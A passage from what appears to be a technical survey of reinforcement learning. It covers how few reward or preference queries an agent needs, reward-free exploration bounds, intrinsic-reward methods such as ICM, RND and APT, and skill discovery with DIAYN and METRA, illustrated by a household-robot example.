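For larger tests, they built a method called QPA, which draws its queries from the most recent episodes, usually the last ten. They compared it with PEBBLE, a widely used method for learning from preferences, and its extension SURF, both of which chose queries by disagreement. The tests covered six movement tasks and three robot-arm tasks, with five runs each. A program answered the queries using the true reward. The table shows some of the final scores alongside those of an agent trained on the true reward.

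| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged running | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid standing | 5,000 | 28 | 45 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Drawer opening (success) | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |

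QPA had the highest average of the three preference methods in every case, but some of the gaps are uncertain. On the drawer task, the standard deviations were above 40 percentage points, far more than the gap between QPA and PEBBLE. The humanoid results show that good selection can't make up for too few queries, since all three methods failed with 5,000 comparisons.

Besides choosing queries differently, QPA trains more often on recent experience than PEBBLE does and cuts each labelled pair into many shorter ones. To isolate the effect of the query rule, Hu and colleagues changed only that rule in PEBBLE and tested it on three of the movement tasks. Performance still improved considerably. When they let QPA draw 20% or 50% of its queries from the agent's whole history, its performance fell. QPA also did better than PEBBLE on the running cheetah with 100 comparisons labelled by two people.

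A bound on the error in the policy's estimated value supports this idea. The error is at most ε/(1 − γ) + α, where ε is the reward model's average error on the states and actions that the current policy visits, α is the further error from estimating long-term value, and γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 adds at most 1 to the error in estimated value. Reward errors on states and actions the policy never visits don't affect the bound. But the bound covers only what the policy already does, and the agent must also try other actions to improve. QPA relies on its learning algorithm to encourage varied behaviour, and Hu and colleagues found that this encouragement mattered a good deal for performance.

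Differences in how the agents were tested help reconcile the results for ReQueST and QPA. ReQueST had its clearest advantage when the agent began from a starting point it had not used in training, and in the navigation task this advantage disappeared when the starting point stayed the same. Hu and colleagues tested their QPA agents in the environments where they had trained, and the agents kept making queries as the policy changed. Recent behaviour is a good guide to what such an agent will need to know next.

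An agent that explores first and makes all its queries before training can't use QPA's rule, because it has no current policy for the task. It can still use what it has learned about the environment to work out which policies would be best under different possible rewards, then query the states where those policies differ, as IDRL does.

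## How few reward queries are enough once the environment has been explored?

On a dry floor, the household robot can be ready for any reward after one night of exploration. The floor has 25 squares, the robot has five actions, and each action on a given square always has the same result, so the robot only has to try each of the 125 combinations once. After that it needs at most 24 step scores. Few environments are this small or this predictable. Theorists have worked out how much exploration a harder environment requires before an agent is ready for any reward, and how many reward queries the agent still needs afterwards.

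### Exploring for a reward that nobody has chosen yet

Jin and colleagues require the data an agent stores during exploration to be good enough to produce an ε-optimal policy for every possible reward function, even if an adversary picks each new reward after seeing the results on the earlier ones. The number of episodes this takes depends on the number of states S, the number of actions A, the number of steps per episode H, and the permitted shortfall in return ε.

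An agent can't learn about every state equally well, because it can rarely reach some of them. Jin and colleagues call a state δ-significant at a given step if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ. In their example, the best policy for reaching one of the states succeeds once in a million episodes, so with δ set to one in 100,000, the agent may ignore that state. There are SH combinations of state and step. Ignoring one that isn't δ-significant lowers expected return by at most δH, so ignoring all of them lowers it by at most δSH². Jin and colleagues set δ to ε/(2SH²), which limits the loss to ε/2.

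Their algorithm has four steps:

1. For every state s and step h, the agent gives itself a reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 otherwise. It trains on this reward with an existing algorithm and keeps the policies that come out. On reaching s, each policy picks its action at random, so that every action gets a try.
2. The agent runs policies drawn at random from this collection and records what happens.
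3. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state.
4. When a reward function arrives, it plans with these estimates. It can use value iteration, which works backwards from the end of the episode and computes the best achievable return from each state.

The rewards in step 1 are intrinsic, so they use no queries. The agents in later sections also explore with intrinsic rewards, though usually without a guarantee like this one.

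The coverage guarantee is that, for any significant state and any action, no policy would take that action there more than 2SAH times as often as the agent did while collecting data. This makes precise the condition from an earlier section that a fixed reward model is safe only if exploration has reached the kinds of behaviour that training will later favour. With enough episodes, the agent can then predict the return of every policy under every reward to within ε. It may still underrate the best policy, plan imperfectly, and overrate the policy it picks. Each of these errors is at most ε, so the final policy is within 3ε of the best, and a slightly stricter accuracy target at the start reduces that gap to ε.

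### The price of not knowing the reward

Ignoring logarithms and a smaller term, the algorithm needs about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes. Jin and colleagues also proved that any algorithm needs at least about H²S²A/ε² episodes to meet the standard. For a single reward known from the start, about H²SA/ε² episodes are enough, so preparing for every reward takes S times as many.

In an environment with 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode, an ε of 1 is 5% of the highest possible return. With that ε, the formula for one known reward gives 160,000 episodes, and the one for all rewards gives 16 million. The formulas leave out constant factors, so these numbers are useful for comparison but don't predict how long a real project would take.

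The extra factor arises because an agent that doesn't know the reward has to learn more about each action. Suppose an action can lead to any of 100 states. If the agent knows the reward, it only has to estimate one number for that action, the average return that follows. If any reward may come later, it has to estimate all 100 probabilities, because the reward could favour any group of those states. Estimating S probabilities to a total error of ε takes about S/ε² tries, compared with 1/ε² for one average. In the proof, Jin and colleagues build an environment where the agent faces this problem in a number of states proportional to S, and a suitable reward can require it to act well in any one of them.

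The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) describes the factor of S as extra exploration done upfront for coverage that later tasks share. In the example, exploring for all rewards takes as many episodes as learning 100 tasks separately, so it saves interaction only when there are more than 100 tasks.

Later work has mostly closed the gap between H⁵ and H². *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Du and Ji, 2020) studies environments whose transition probabilities stay the same throughout the episode. Its algorithm needs about S²A/ε² episodes, where ε is a fraction of the highest possible return, and the number depends only logarithmically on H. At an ε of 5% this is again 16 million episodes, which matches the lower limit in the example apart from logarithmic factors.

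If the transition probabilities may change from step to step, reward-free exploration takes about H³S²A/ε² episodes. Ménard and colleagues gave an algorithm that achieves this in 2021, and Ridel and Cohen (2026) proved in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* that no algorithm can do substantially better. Learning for one known reward takes about H³SA/ε² episodes in such environments, so reward-free exploration still takes about S times as many.

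The choice of exploration goal matters too. A natural goal is to spread visits as evenly as possible over the states, but Jin and colleagues proved only that this works with a number of episodes that grows as S⁵. Ridel and Cohen start from a different goal, the sum of the logarithms of the visit probabilities. Under this goal, doubling the visits to a rare state and action counts as much as doubling the visits to a common one, which strongly discourages the agent from neglecting anything it can reach.

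### A fixed list of tasks

An agent rarely has to be ready for every possible reward. In *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020) considered N tasks that are fixed in advance but unknown to the agent while it explores. Their algorithm, UCBZero, treats all rewards as zero and adds a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. It needs about log(N) · H⁵SA/ε² episodes, which avoids the extra factor of S that comes with preparing for every possible reward. For a thousand tasks, log(N) is only about 7.

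In UCBZero's setting, the agent receives a sampled, possibly noisy reward for every stored transition, separately for each task, rather than the reward function itself. UCBZero therefore reduces interaction with the environment but not reward queries, since each task needs as many labels as the agent took steps. The noise also explains the logarithmic dependence on the number of tasks. With more tasks, the samples for at least one of them are more likely to be misleading, and no finite data set is enough for an unlimited number of tasks.

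A fixed list of tasks can also fail to save episodes at ordinary levels of accuracy. In the example with 100 states, UCBZero's formula gives about 8.8 billion episodes for a thousand tasks, while the formula for Ménard and colleagues' algorithm, which covers all rewards, gives 320 million. UCBZero avoids the factor of S but has two extra factors of H, which matter more with 20 steps per episode.

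In 2024, Li and colleagues reduced the main term for a fixed list to H³SA/ε², or 3.2 million episodes in the example. But their bound also has a second term, H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε, and the main term is larger only if ε is below about two trillionths, on a scale of 0 to 20. Ridel and Cohen kept the same main term and cut the second to H⁴S²A/ε, which is still 6.4 billion episodes in the example. Their main term is larger only if ε is below 1/(SH), here 0.0005. The algorithms may well do better than these guarantees, but there is no proof yet that having a short list reduces the number of episodes needed to find a policy within 5% of the best.

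### When a few features describe the environment

All these formulas grow with the number of states, which makes them useless for an agent that sees camera images. One solution is to assume a linear Markov decision process, in which each state-action pair has d known numbers, called features, and both the reward and the transition probabilities are weighted sums of these features. The agent can then learn about states it has never visited from states with similar features.

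*On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) showed that about d³H⁶/ε² episodes of exploration are enough under this assumption, however many states and actions there are. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lowered this to d²H⁵/ε² and proved that an agent that knows its reward from the start still needs at least d²H²/ε² episodes. Apart from factors of H, not knowing the reward therefore doesn't increase the number of episodes needed. In the hardest linear environments, an agent has to explore every direction of the feature space whether or not it knows the reward.

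This is consistent with the factor of S in the earlier results. An ordinary table of states is a linear environment with one feature for each state-action pair, so d = SA and d² = S²A², which is larger than the S²A of the general result. The linear results help only when d is much smaller than SA, and they apply only to later rewards that are weighted sums of the same features.

### Easy to learn, expensive to ask for

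A simple count by Zhang, Ma and Singla supports Jin and colleagues' remark that learning the reward is usually not the statistical barrier. A table of rewards has SA entries, while a table of transition probabilities has S²A. In the example, that is 400 rewards and 40,000 transition probabilities, so the reward makes up about 1% of what the agent has to learn. With 100 different tasks, the agent would have as many rewards to learn as transition probabilities.

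The remark is about the number of samples, not the cost of each one. At the invented prices used earlier, $0.00001 per step and $0.05 per query, an agent that learns one known task in 160,000 episodes takes 3.2 million steps, which cost $32. Querying the reward at every step adds $160,000, nearly the entire cost, even though the reward is easy to learn and the queries keep returning the same 400 numbers.

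The agent can avoid repeat queries by storing the answers. If they are exact, it can query each state-action pair just once while learning the task, for 20 dollars in total. Exploring first wouldn't reduce the number of queries, and it would raise the cost of the steps to 3,200 dollars, which pays off only if about 100 tasks share the exploration.

Exploring first has other advantages when the answers come from people. The agent can ask all its questions in one batch, so nobody has to wait between them. It has also already learned which states it can reach when it starts asking. And if answers are noisy, or there are too many states to ask about each one, it can choose a small set of questions whose answers let it infer the rewards of the other states.

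### Kong and Yang's theorem

Kong and Yang proved how small that set can be when a fallible person labels stored state-action pairs as good or bad. For each pair z, f(z) is the probability that the person answers "good", and the true reward is 1 if f(z) is above one half and 0 otherwise.

The agent works with a fixed class of candidate functions for f. To choose a query, it considers all the candidates that roughly agree with one another on the pairs it has already picked, and finds the pair on which two of them differ most. This rule doesn't use the answers, so the agent can choose every query before any are answered. It then fits f to the answers, rounds the result to a reward of 0 or 1, and plans with this reward and its stored transitions.

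The total number of queries is at most of the order of

H · dim_R² / Δ²,

again leaving out logarithms. The formula rests on three ideas that need some explanation.

The dimension dim_R measures how complicated the reward can be. It is roughly the length of the longest list of questions in which the earlier answers never determine the next one. If the reward is a weighted sum of three features of a room, such as the distance to the door, the distance to the sofa and whether there is carpet, the dimension is about three, whether the room has 25 squares or 25,000. Kong and Yang also include a measure of how many different functions the class contains, which is about the same for weighted sums. The factor H appears because the agent learns a separate reward for each step of the episode.

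Realisability means that the true f is one of the candidates. If the owner also cares about sunlight and no candidate includes it, the theorem doesn't apply.

The margin Δ is the smallest distance between f(z) and one half. A person who is right at least 80% of the time on every question has a margin of 0.3, so 1/Δ² is about 11. At 55%, the margin is 0.05 and 1/Δ² is 400.

The formula does not depend on ε or on how complicated the environment is. In the proof, each new query reduces the disagreement among the candidates, and after N queries the largest remaining disagreement is about dim_R/√N. Once this falls below the margin, which takes about dim_R²/Δ² queries, every remaining candidate is on the same side of one half as the true f, so the learned reward is exactly right on all the pairs in the data. A more accurate policy needs more exploration to improve the estimates of the transitions.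 In an environment with a table of states, halving ε roughly quadruples the number of episodes but leaves the number of queries unchanged.

For comparison, Kong and Yang say that standard algorithms need a number of rewards that grows as 1/ε² and also depends on the transitions. Those algorithms receive a reward at every step, so part of the improvement comes from not querying repeatedly.

The theorem is useful only if the reward is much simpler than the environment. If any table of rewards is possible, the dimension is the number of state-action pairs, which is 400 in the example. With a margin of 0.3, the formula then gives about 36 million queries. Asking about each of the 8,000 combinations of state, action and step fifty times and taking the majority answer would need only 400,000 queries.

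The independence from ε also relies on the margin. Kong and Yang analyse a weaker assumption under which the answers to some questions can be arbitrarily close to 50/50, as long as the agent seldom meets those questions. The bound on queries then grows at least as fast as 1/ε⁴ and depends on the numbers of states and actions. The number of exploration steps grows only as 1/ε², so for small enough ε the bound exceeds the number of steps the agent took. The weaker assumption is probably more realistic for many tasks, because people find some choices close.

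### What happened in simulation

Kong and Yang tested the method on small random environments with 20 states and two steps per episode. The first step had ten actions and the second had three. The reward depended on five features. A program gave the noisy answers. The results are averages over 100 trials.

With a margin of 0.05, the agent needed about 70 chosen queries to find a policy within 0.02 of the best, compared with about 200 queries drawn at random from the same stored experience. To get within 0.01, it needed about 150 chosen queries, after roughly 2,000 environment steps. With 100 queries, the average error fell from 0.05 at a margin of 0.02 to 0.02 at a margin of 0.05 and 0.005 at a margin of 0.1.

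These environments are tiny. Every episode starts in the same state, so the agent can encounter at most 10 state-action pairs at the first step and 60 at the second. Seventy queries is about one for each of those pairs. That is still a good result with such a noisy teacher, because a single answer that may be right only 55% of the time provides very little information. The agent must have combined answers from different pairs through the five features. But the experiment doesn't show that a few queries are enough in a large environment. The ratio of 13 steps to one query is also small compared with the thousands of steps per query in the practical system that Kong and Yang cite.

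With two steps, five features and a margin of 0.05, the theorem's formula gives 20,000 queries even without its constants and logarithmic factors, which is over a hundred times as many as the agent needed. The formula is more useful for understanding what makes queries necessary than for estimating how many a project should plan for.

### Comparisons instead of labels

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result for preference queries in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and that a person prefers an episode whose return is higher by x with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This probability is 50% when the returns are equal and 73% when x is 1.

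The agent first learns the transitions without reward. It then looks for two policies whose expected features differ in a direction that its earlier pairs haven't covered, and repeats this until it has enough pairs. It runs each pair of policies once and shows the episodes to a person, again in one batch. Finally, it fits the reward weights to the person's answers and plans with them. The choice of policies doesn't depend on the reward, so the same episodes can be used for many tasks.

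If we leave out H and some constants, Zhan and colleagues' method needs about κ²d²/ε² comparisons, while an earlier method by Pacchiano and colleagues needs (S²Ad + κ²d²)/ε². The earlier method uses a comparison for every pair of episodes it collects. Zhan and colleagues collect about as many episodes in total, but they learn the transitions without human answers, so S and A don't appear in their number of comparisons.

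Unlike Kong and Yang's bound, this one depends on ε, because a weight can take any value and each further digit of precision takes more comparisons. A yes/no reward with a margin can be learned exactly from a limited number of answers.

The quantity κ is 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the person's probability of choosing the better episode when the two returns are as far apart as they can be. It is large when the person is almost sure to choose the better episode, because the choice then reveals little about the size of the difference. If returns can differ by at most 1, κ is about 5, and if they can differ by 5, it is about 150. For the environment with 100 states and 4 actions, and a reward with five features, Zhan and colleagues' formula gives about 310 times fewer comparisons than the earlier method's when κ is about 5. When κ is about 150, κ²d² is so large that the formula gives only about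 a quarter fewer.

For the household robot, whose returns range from 0 to 20, κ would be almost 500 million, making the bound too loose to be informative. Oddly, this guarantee gets worse as the person's preferences become clearer, whereas Kong and Yang's guarantee improves with a more reliable teacher.

Zhan and colleagues propose instead asking the person which of two actions is better in a given state, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards. The relevant difference is then the return lost through one wrong action. On the robot's floor this is at most 2, because a step in the wrong direction takes one more step to undo, so κ falls to about 9.5. But the person now has to know how well the robot could do after each action, which is easy on an empty floor but much harder in a task that the person couldn't perform.

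*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) presents a method that uses randomised exploration and is easier to compute than methods based on optimism. It collects pairs of episodes in batches and uses statistical experimental design to choose which pairs to show for comparison. In the paper's tests, the method was competitive with learning from the true reward and needed only a small number of comparisons.

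### Which assumptions fail in large environments

The guarantees for tabular settings require the agent to visit the same states many times. A robot with a camera may never receive the same image twice, so its visit count for each image would be zero or one.

The linear results avoid counting but require the right features in advance. In practice these would probably come from a neural network, and Steier warns that applying the linear bounds to arbitrary network features breaks the bounds' assumptions and can create false confidence. He suggests testing the features on data from a random policy. The researcher fits predictions of future return to part of the data, then measures on the rest how closely each step's prediction matches the reward plus the next step's prediction. If the errors grow with episode length, the features are inadequate.

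Exploring without a reward can take far more episodes under a weaker assumption. Wang and colleagues considered features that describe only the optimal value of each action, meaning the best return the agent can get after taking it. In an environment without randomness, such features let an agent that knows its reward learn in a reasonable number of episodes, but an agent that explores without a reward may need a number that grows exponentially. They also found that this exponential growth disappears in these environments if the agent has a simulator that it can start from any state. This favours video games and simulated robots over real robots, which have to travel to a state before they can try anything there.

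Kong and Yang's bound on queries also depends on the exploration. They prove that the learned reward is right on the stored pairs, and then need the data to cover everything a good policy might visit. For linear environments, they also assume that no feature is negative, which lets the learned reward carry over to unvisited states. If exploration misses a region, the agent has no stored pairs from it to ask about, and more queries about the rest of the environment can't make up for that.

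## What can an agent learn before it is given a reward?

The algorithms in the last section explore to collect data. Researchers who train neural networks without a reward usually also want to keep something the networks have learned. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) distinguish three such products: a representation of the observations, a model of the dynamics, and a set of behaviours. Including the data, a reward-free stage can therefore produce four things.

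Data, representations, dynamics models and behaviours can each reduce the number of reward queries in a different way. Data are stored transitions that a person can label later. A representation turns each observation, such as a camera image, into a short list of numbers. If the reward depends on those numbers in a simple way, a few labels may be enough to learn it. A dynamics model predicts where each action leads, so the agent can plan for a new reward or, like ReQueST, request labels for episodes simulated by the model. Behaviours are policies the agent can already carry out. If the household robot has learned to drive to each corner of the room, it can find out which corner its owner prefers by trying all four and getting one success label for each.

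Before an agent has a task, the intrinsic reward determines which states it visits, and therefore what it learns. Most intrinsic rewards favour surprising outcomes, visits to a wide range of states, or skills that an observer could tell apart.

### Rewards for surprise

The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), from *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), rewards the agent for reaching situations it predicted badly. One network, the encoder φ, turns each observation into features. Another, the forward model f, predicts the next observation's features from the present features and the action. The reward is proportional to the squared error of that prediction:

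r = (η/2) · ‖f(φ(s), a) − φ(s′)‖²,

where η sets the scale. As the agent gets used to a place, its predictions improve, the reward there falls, and the agent moves on.

Rewarding a robot for prediction error causes a problem when something never becomes predictable. Suppose a faulty lamp in the robot's room is on or off with equal probability at each step, and the forward model has to predict 1 for on and 0 for off. Its best prediction is 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25 at every step, however long the robot watches. Everywhere else the error shrinks towards zero, so the robot ends up staying in front of the lamp.

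ICM partly avoids this problem by training the encoder together with an inverse model, which predicts the action taken between two successive observations. The lamp doesn't help with that prediction, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent it, and *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that the agent gets no reward for reaching inherently unpredictable states. But this only works for noise the agent can't influence. If the robot has a button that sets the lamp at random, a change in the lamp reveals that the robot pressed the button. Training then pushes the encoder to represent the lamp, which the forward model still can't predict.

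The encoder also matters for transfer. Xie and colleagues report that a random, untrained encoder is good enough for exploring the training environment, but that learned features, such as those from an inverse model, generalise better.

Random network distillation (RND) gives the agent something easier to predict. It fixes a network g with random weights and trains a second network ĝ to reproduce g's output on the observations the agent has seen. The reward is ‖ĝ(s′) − g(s′)‖², which is large for unfamiliar observations. The robot soon learns to recognise a lit lamp and an unlit one, and it no longer has to predict which it will see next. The reward falls more slowly for a screen full of random static, because each frame is new.

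A third method, Disagreement, trains several forward models and uses the variance of their predictions as the reward. If three models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for the lamp, the variance is 0.06. Once they have all learned to predict 0.5, the variance is 0, even though each prediction is still off by 0.5 at every step. Xie and colleagues draw this distinction between prediction error and prediction uncertainty. However, the models may agree too soon. If they all make the same wrong prediction about a room the robot has never entered, the robot gets no reward for entering it.

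### Rewards for spreading out

Another way to explore is to make the visited states as varied as possible. The usual measure of variety is entropy, which is highest when the agent visits all states equally often. Calculating it directly requires the probability of each state, and that is very hard to estimate for images. Liu and Abbeel (2021), in *Behavior From the Void*, avoid the calculation in their method, APT (active pre-training), by measuring how far each state lies from its nearest neighbours in a sample of stored experience. A state with distant neighbours is in a thinly explored region. If z is the state's representation, with n numbers, and z⁽¹⁾ to z⁽ᵏ⁾ are its k nearest neighbours, the reward is

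r = log(1 + (1/k) · Σⱼ ‖z − z⁽ʲ⁾‖ⁿ).

We can represent each square of the household robot's floor by its column and row, so n is 2 and the formula uses squared distances. Suppose the sample contains four squares and k is also 2.

| Square | Squared distances to its two nearest neighbours | Average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 and 1 | 1 | log 2 = 0.69 |
| (1, 0) | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | log 2.5 = 0.92 |
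| (0, 1) | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | log 2.5 = 0.92 |
| (4, 3) | 18 and 20 | 19 | log 20 = 3.00 |

The isolated square has by far the highest reward, so the robot learns to go back there. It will probably visit nearby squares on the way. Once (4, 2) and (3, 3) are in the sample, the squared distances from (4, 3) to its two nearest neighbors are both 1, and its reward drops to 0.69.

With camera images, performance depends heavily on the representation. APT learns one through contrastive learning. It makes two slightly shifted and recoloured versions of each image, then trains the encoder to place them closer to each other than to other images. ProtoRL, a related method, also learns a set of reference points, called prototypes, which summarise the experience so far and are used to keep the comparison sample varied. Liu and Abbeel report that after 5 million reward-free steps, APT clearly outperformed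 an agent that learned from scratch, while pre-training with a bonus based on estimated visit counts gave no advantage. They think the count-based method failed because it is hard to estimate from pixels how common an image is.

This kind of exploration also fails in a large state space, even without noise. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) tested several methods that reward surprise or spread, using a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. Ant's state is 29 numbers, most of which describe the body's pose and movement. These numbers can combine in so many ways that an agent can keep finding unfamiliar poses without walking anywhere. In the tests, agents trained with these methods mostly moved chaotically and did not fully explore the floor.

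### Rewards for skills that can be told apart

The methods so far reward new experience, but they don't aim to produce a set of useful behaviours. Skill-learning methods do. They give the policy an extra input z, which selects the skill, and reward the agent when an observer could work out z from the states it visits. In DIAYN (short for "diversity is all you need"), the observer is a network q, called the discriminator, and the reward is

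r = log q(z | s) − log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of choosing that skill at the start of the episode. On average, this is a lower bound on the mutual information I(S; Z), which measures how much a state reveals about the skill.

Suppose the robot has four equally likely skills. The maximum reward is log 1 − log ¼, or 1.39, which the robot gets when the discriminator always recognises the skill. It can achieve this by standing on the dock with one skill and on the three squares around it with the others, leaving 21 of the 25 squares unvisited. Driving to the four corners of the room would get no more reward per step, and possibly less, because the skills would share some squares on the way.

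*Wasserstein Distance Maximizing Intrinsic Control* (2021) also describes this failure, in which an observer can tell the skills apart but they hardly leave the starting state. The reward can even discourage exploration. The discriminator has no training data from a square that no skill has visited, so it may give each skill a probability of ¼ there. The reward on that square is then log ¼ − log ¼, or 0, while the reward on the familiar squares near the dock is 1.39.

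DIAYN adds a bonus for random actions, which encourages some variety, but too much randomness makes the skills hard to tell apart. *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that if every skill chose its actions uniformly at random, nobody could infer the skill from what the agent does.

Mutual information can also be written as H(S) − H(S | Z), the spread of all visited states minus the spread within each skill. APS (active pre-training with successor features) uses this form, estimating the first term from APT's nearest-neighbour distances and the second from how well the state's features match the skill. Its reward therefore explicitly encourages exploration.

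### Skills that cover distance

Mutual information registers whether two skills differ and ignores how far apart they are. METRA (metric-aware abstraction), the method of Park and colleagues, adds a distance. It measures the distance between two states by the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one to the other. The method learns a map φ from states to points in a small space, under the condition that states one step apart are at most 1 apart on the map. A skill z is a direction on this map, and the reward is the progress made in that direction:

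r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z.

Over an episode the intermediate terms cancel, leaving (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z, the distance from start to end along z. If φ records the household robot's column and row, the skill "right" earns 4 for crossing the room, 1 for stopping on the next square, and 0 for moving back and forth. The four skills that barely moved but scored well under the discriminator would now earn very little.

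Measuring distance in steps also helps with the problem of endless poses. Ant can change pose in a few steps but needs many to cross the floor. The map has only a few dimensions, and training uses them for whatever takes the most steps to traverse, which here is position. Counting steps works equally well for image observations, where the distance between two sets of pixels may be meaningless.

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated robots and scenes. Only METRA learned to move a four-legged robot and a humanoid in various directions from camera images alone, though the researchers had coloured the floor so that the images showed where the robot was. To test whether the skills were useful, they froze them and trained a controller to choose among them for five downstream tasks. METRA did best or nearly best on all five. The agent didn't need a controller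 to reach a given place, because it could use the direction from its present position to the goal on the map as the skill.

If a robot can drop off a ledge in one step but needs thirty steps to climb back, METRA's map must still put the top and bottom within a distance of 1 of each other, so its training does little to distinguish them. METRA's skills also move in straight lines on the map, which may leave out some behaviours. Park and colleagues say that METRA could make better use of its environment steps, since it updates its networks only once every 4 to 16 steps on the image-based tasks. This matters more on a real robot than in a fast simulator.

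There is some dispute about why METRA works. Park and colleagues credit the switch from mutual information to a measure that takes distance into account. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) found in *Can a MISL Fly?* that the algorithm enforces the distance limit only on average, not for each pair of neighbouring states. Under this average limit, the way METRA learns its map is approximately a standard way of maximising mutual information, and its reward for the policy amounts to mutual information plus an exploration bonus. They used this interpretation to build a simpler method, which did about as well as METRA on six control tasks. The older framework may therefore have been sound and lacked only an incentive for exploration. Whichever explanation is right, *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) still starts from METRA's reward formula.

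### A policy that can hold several behaviours

An agent can collect varied data through exploration and still learn a poor policy. Most of these agents use a policy that picks actions around a single preferred one. If the stored experience contains as many left turns as right turns at a junction, a policy fitted to that data may average them and send the agent straight into the wall.

Ying, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploratory Diffusion Policy for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, use a diffusion model instead, the type of network behind many image generators. It learns by adding random noise to the stored actions and predicting what noise was added, and it can represent left and right turns as separate options. The size of its error also serves as the intrinsic reward:

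r(s, a) = average of ‖ε_θ(aₜ | s, t) − ε‖²,

where ε is the added noise, aₜ is the action after noise of strength t, and ε_θ is the network's prediction. The error tends to be large for actions that are rare in the stored data, so the agent tries those next. Generating an action with a diffusion model takes several rounds of computation, so a simpler policy, trained on this reward, does the exploring.

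In three simulated mazes, with 500,000 reward-free steps each, this agent covered clearly more ground than RND and two skill-learning methods. The comparison also showed why the data an agent collects and the behaviours it learns need separate evaluation. While exploring, RND's agent covered about as much of the maze as the skill-learning agents, but its final policy often repeated nearly the same path. The skill-learning agents kept more variety, up to the 16 skills they were allowed, and the diffusion policy kept the most.

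After fine-tuning on the benchmark of Laskin and colleagues, the method did better than the pure exploration methods and about as well as the best skill-learning one. But the researchers had added RND's reward to their own for those runs, so the results can't be attributed to the new reward alone. With only RND's reward, the agent still did better than plain RND on four tasks with a four-legged robot, and adding the new reward improved it further. The richer policy and the new reward both seem to help, though four tasks on one robot are weak evidence of how much each contributes.

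### The polytope of state distributions

Jin and colleagues proved that an agent in a small environment can prepare for every possible reward if it has enough data, but it still has to plan once the reward is given. Could it instead learn a set of skills that already includes an optimal policy for every reward?

Eysenbach and colleagues answer this question with geometry. They describe a policy by the share of time it spends in each state, with later steps discounted. For example, a robot might move between a kitchen and a hall through a doorway. It can stay in either room as long as it likes, but it must leave the doorway after one step. It always gets into the doorway from the kitchen on the first try, but a raised sill stops half its attempts from the hall. Any policy's shares for the kitchen, hall and doorway add up to 1, so the policy can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners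 stand for spending all the time in one place.

Not every point in the triangle is achievable, since the robot can't live in the doorway. The achievable points form a convex shape, because the robot can mix any two policies by tossing a coin at the start of each episode. With three states this shape is a polygon, and with more states it is a polytope, the same thing in higher dimensions. Over a long run (where discounting hardly matters), four policies form the corners here:

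| Policy | Kitchen | Hall | Doorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Go between kitchen and doorway | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Go between hall and doorway | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

If the reward depends only on the state, a policy's average reward is the sum, over states, of each state's share times its reward. A weighted sum like this always reaches its maximum at a corner of the shape, so every reward has an optimal corner. Each corner is also optimal for some reward, so a complete set of skills would need all the corners.

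### Which corners the skills miss

Skills that maximise mutual information don't include them all. Eysenbach and colleagues write the mutual information as the average divergence between each skill's state distribution p and the average distribution q over all skills, where

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) · log(p(s)/q(s)).

To maximise it, the algorithm gives probability only to the policies furthest from the average. In the example, the robot at the maximum stays in the kitchen 1/3 of the time, stays in the hall 4/9 of the time, and goes between kitchen and doorway the remaining 2/9. The average distribution is then 4/9 kitchen, 4/9 hall and 1/9 doorway. Each of the three policies it uses diverges from this average by 1.17 bits. The fourth policy diverges by only 0.92 bits, so it gets no probability.

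The owner would sometimes need that policy. If the reward is 1 in the doorway, 0.5 in the hall and 0 in the kitchen, going between the hall and the doorway gives an average reward of 0.67 per step, while the best of the three learned skills gives 0.5.

Asking for more than |S| skills in an environment with |S| states generally produces only duplicates. The average distribution has |S| − 1 free numbers, and its common distance to the skills adds one more, which makes |S| unknowns. Each different skill must lie at exactly that distance, which adds one equation, so barring coincidences there can be at most |S| different skills. There can be as many as |A| to the power |S| corners, where |A| is the number of actions. For the household robot, with 25 squares and five actions, that is at most 25 different skills and up to 3 × 10¹⁷ corners.

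Some natural fixes also fail. Eysenbach and colleagues tried including actions in the mutual information, but in their example this still found only three of six corners. They also considered training a separate policy for each state-action pair, with a reward for that pair alone. In a three-state example, none of these policies was optimal for a reward that was equal in two of the states. Jin and colleagues' exploration algorithm also trains policies for single states, but only to collect data.

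### The best place to start from

The same skills turn out to be optimal in another sense. Suppose the agent starts from some state distribution ρ, then learns of a reward r and moves to a new distribution ρ\*. It pays for any return it still misses compared with the best policy, which is its regret, and for how far it had to move. The theorem says

min over ρ, max over r, of [ regret + D(ρ\* ‖ ρ) ] = max I(S; Z),

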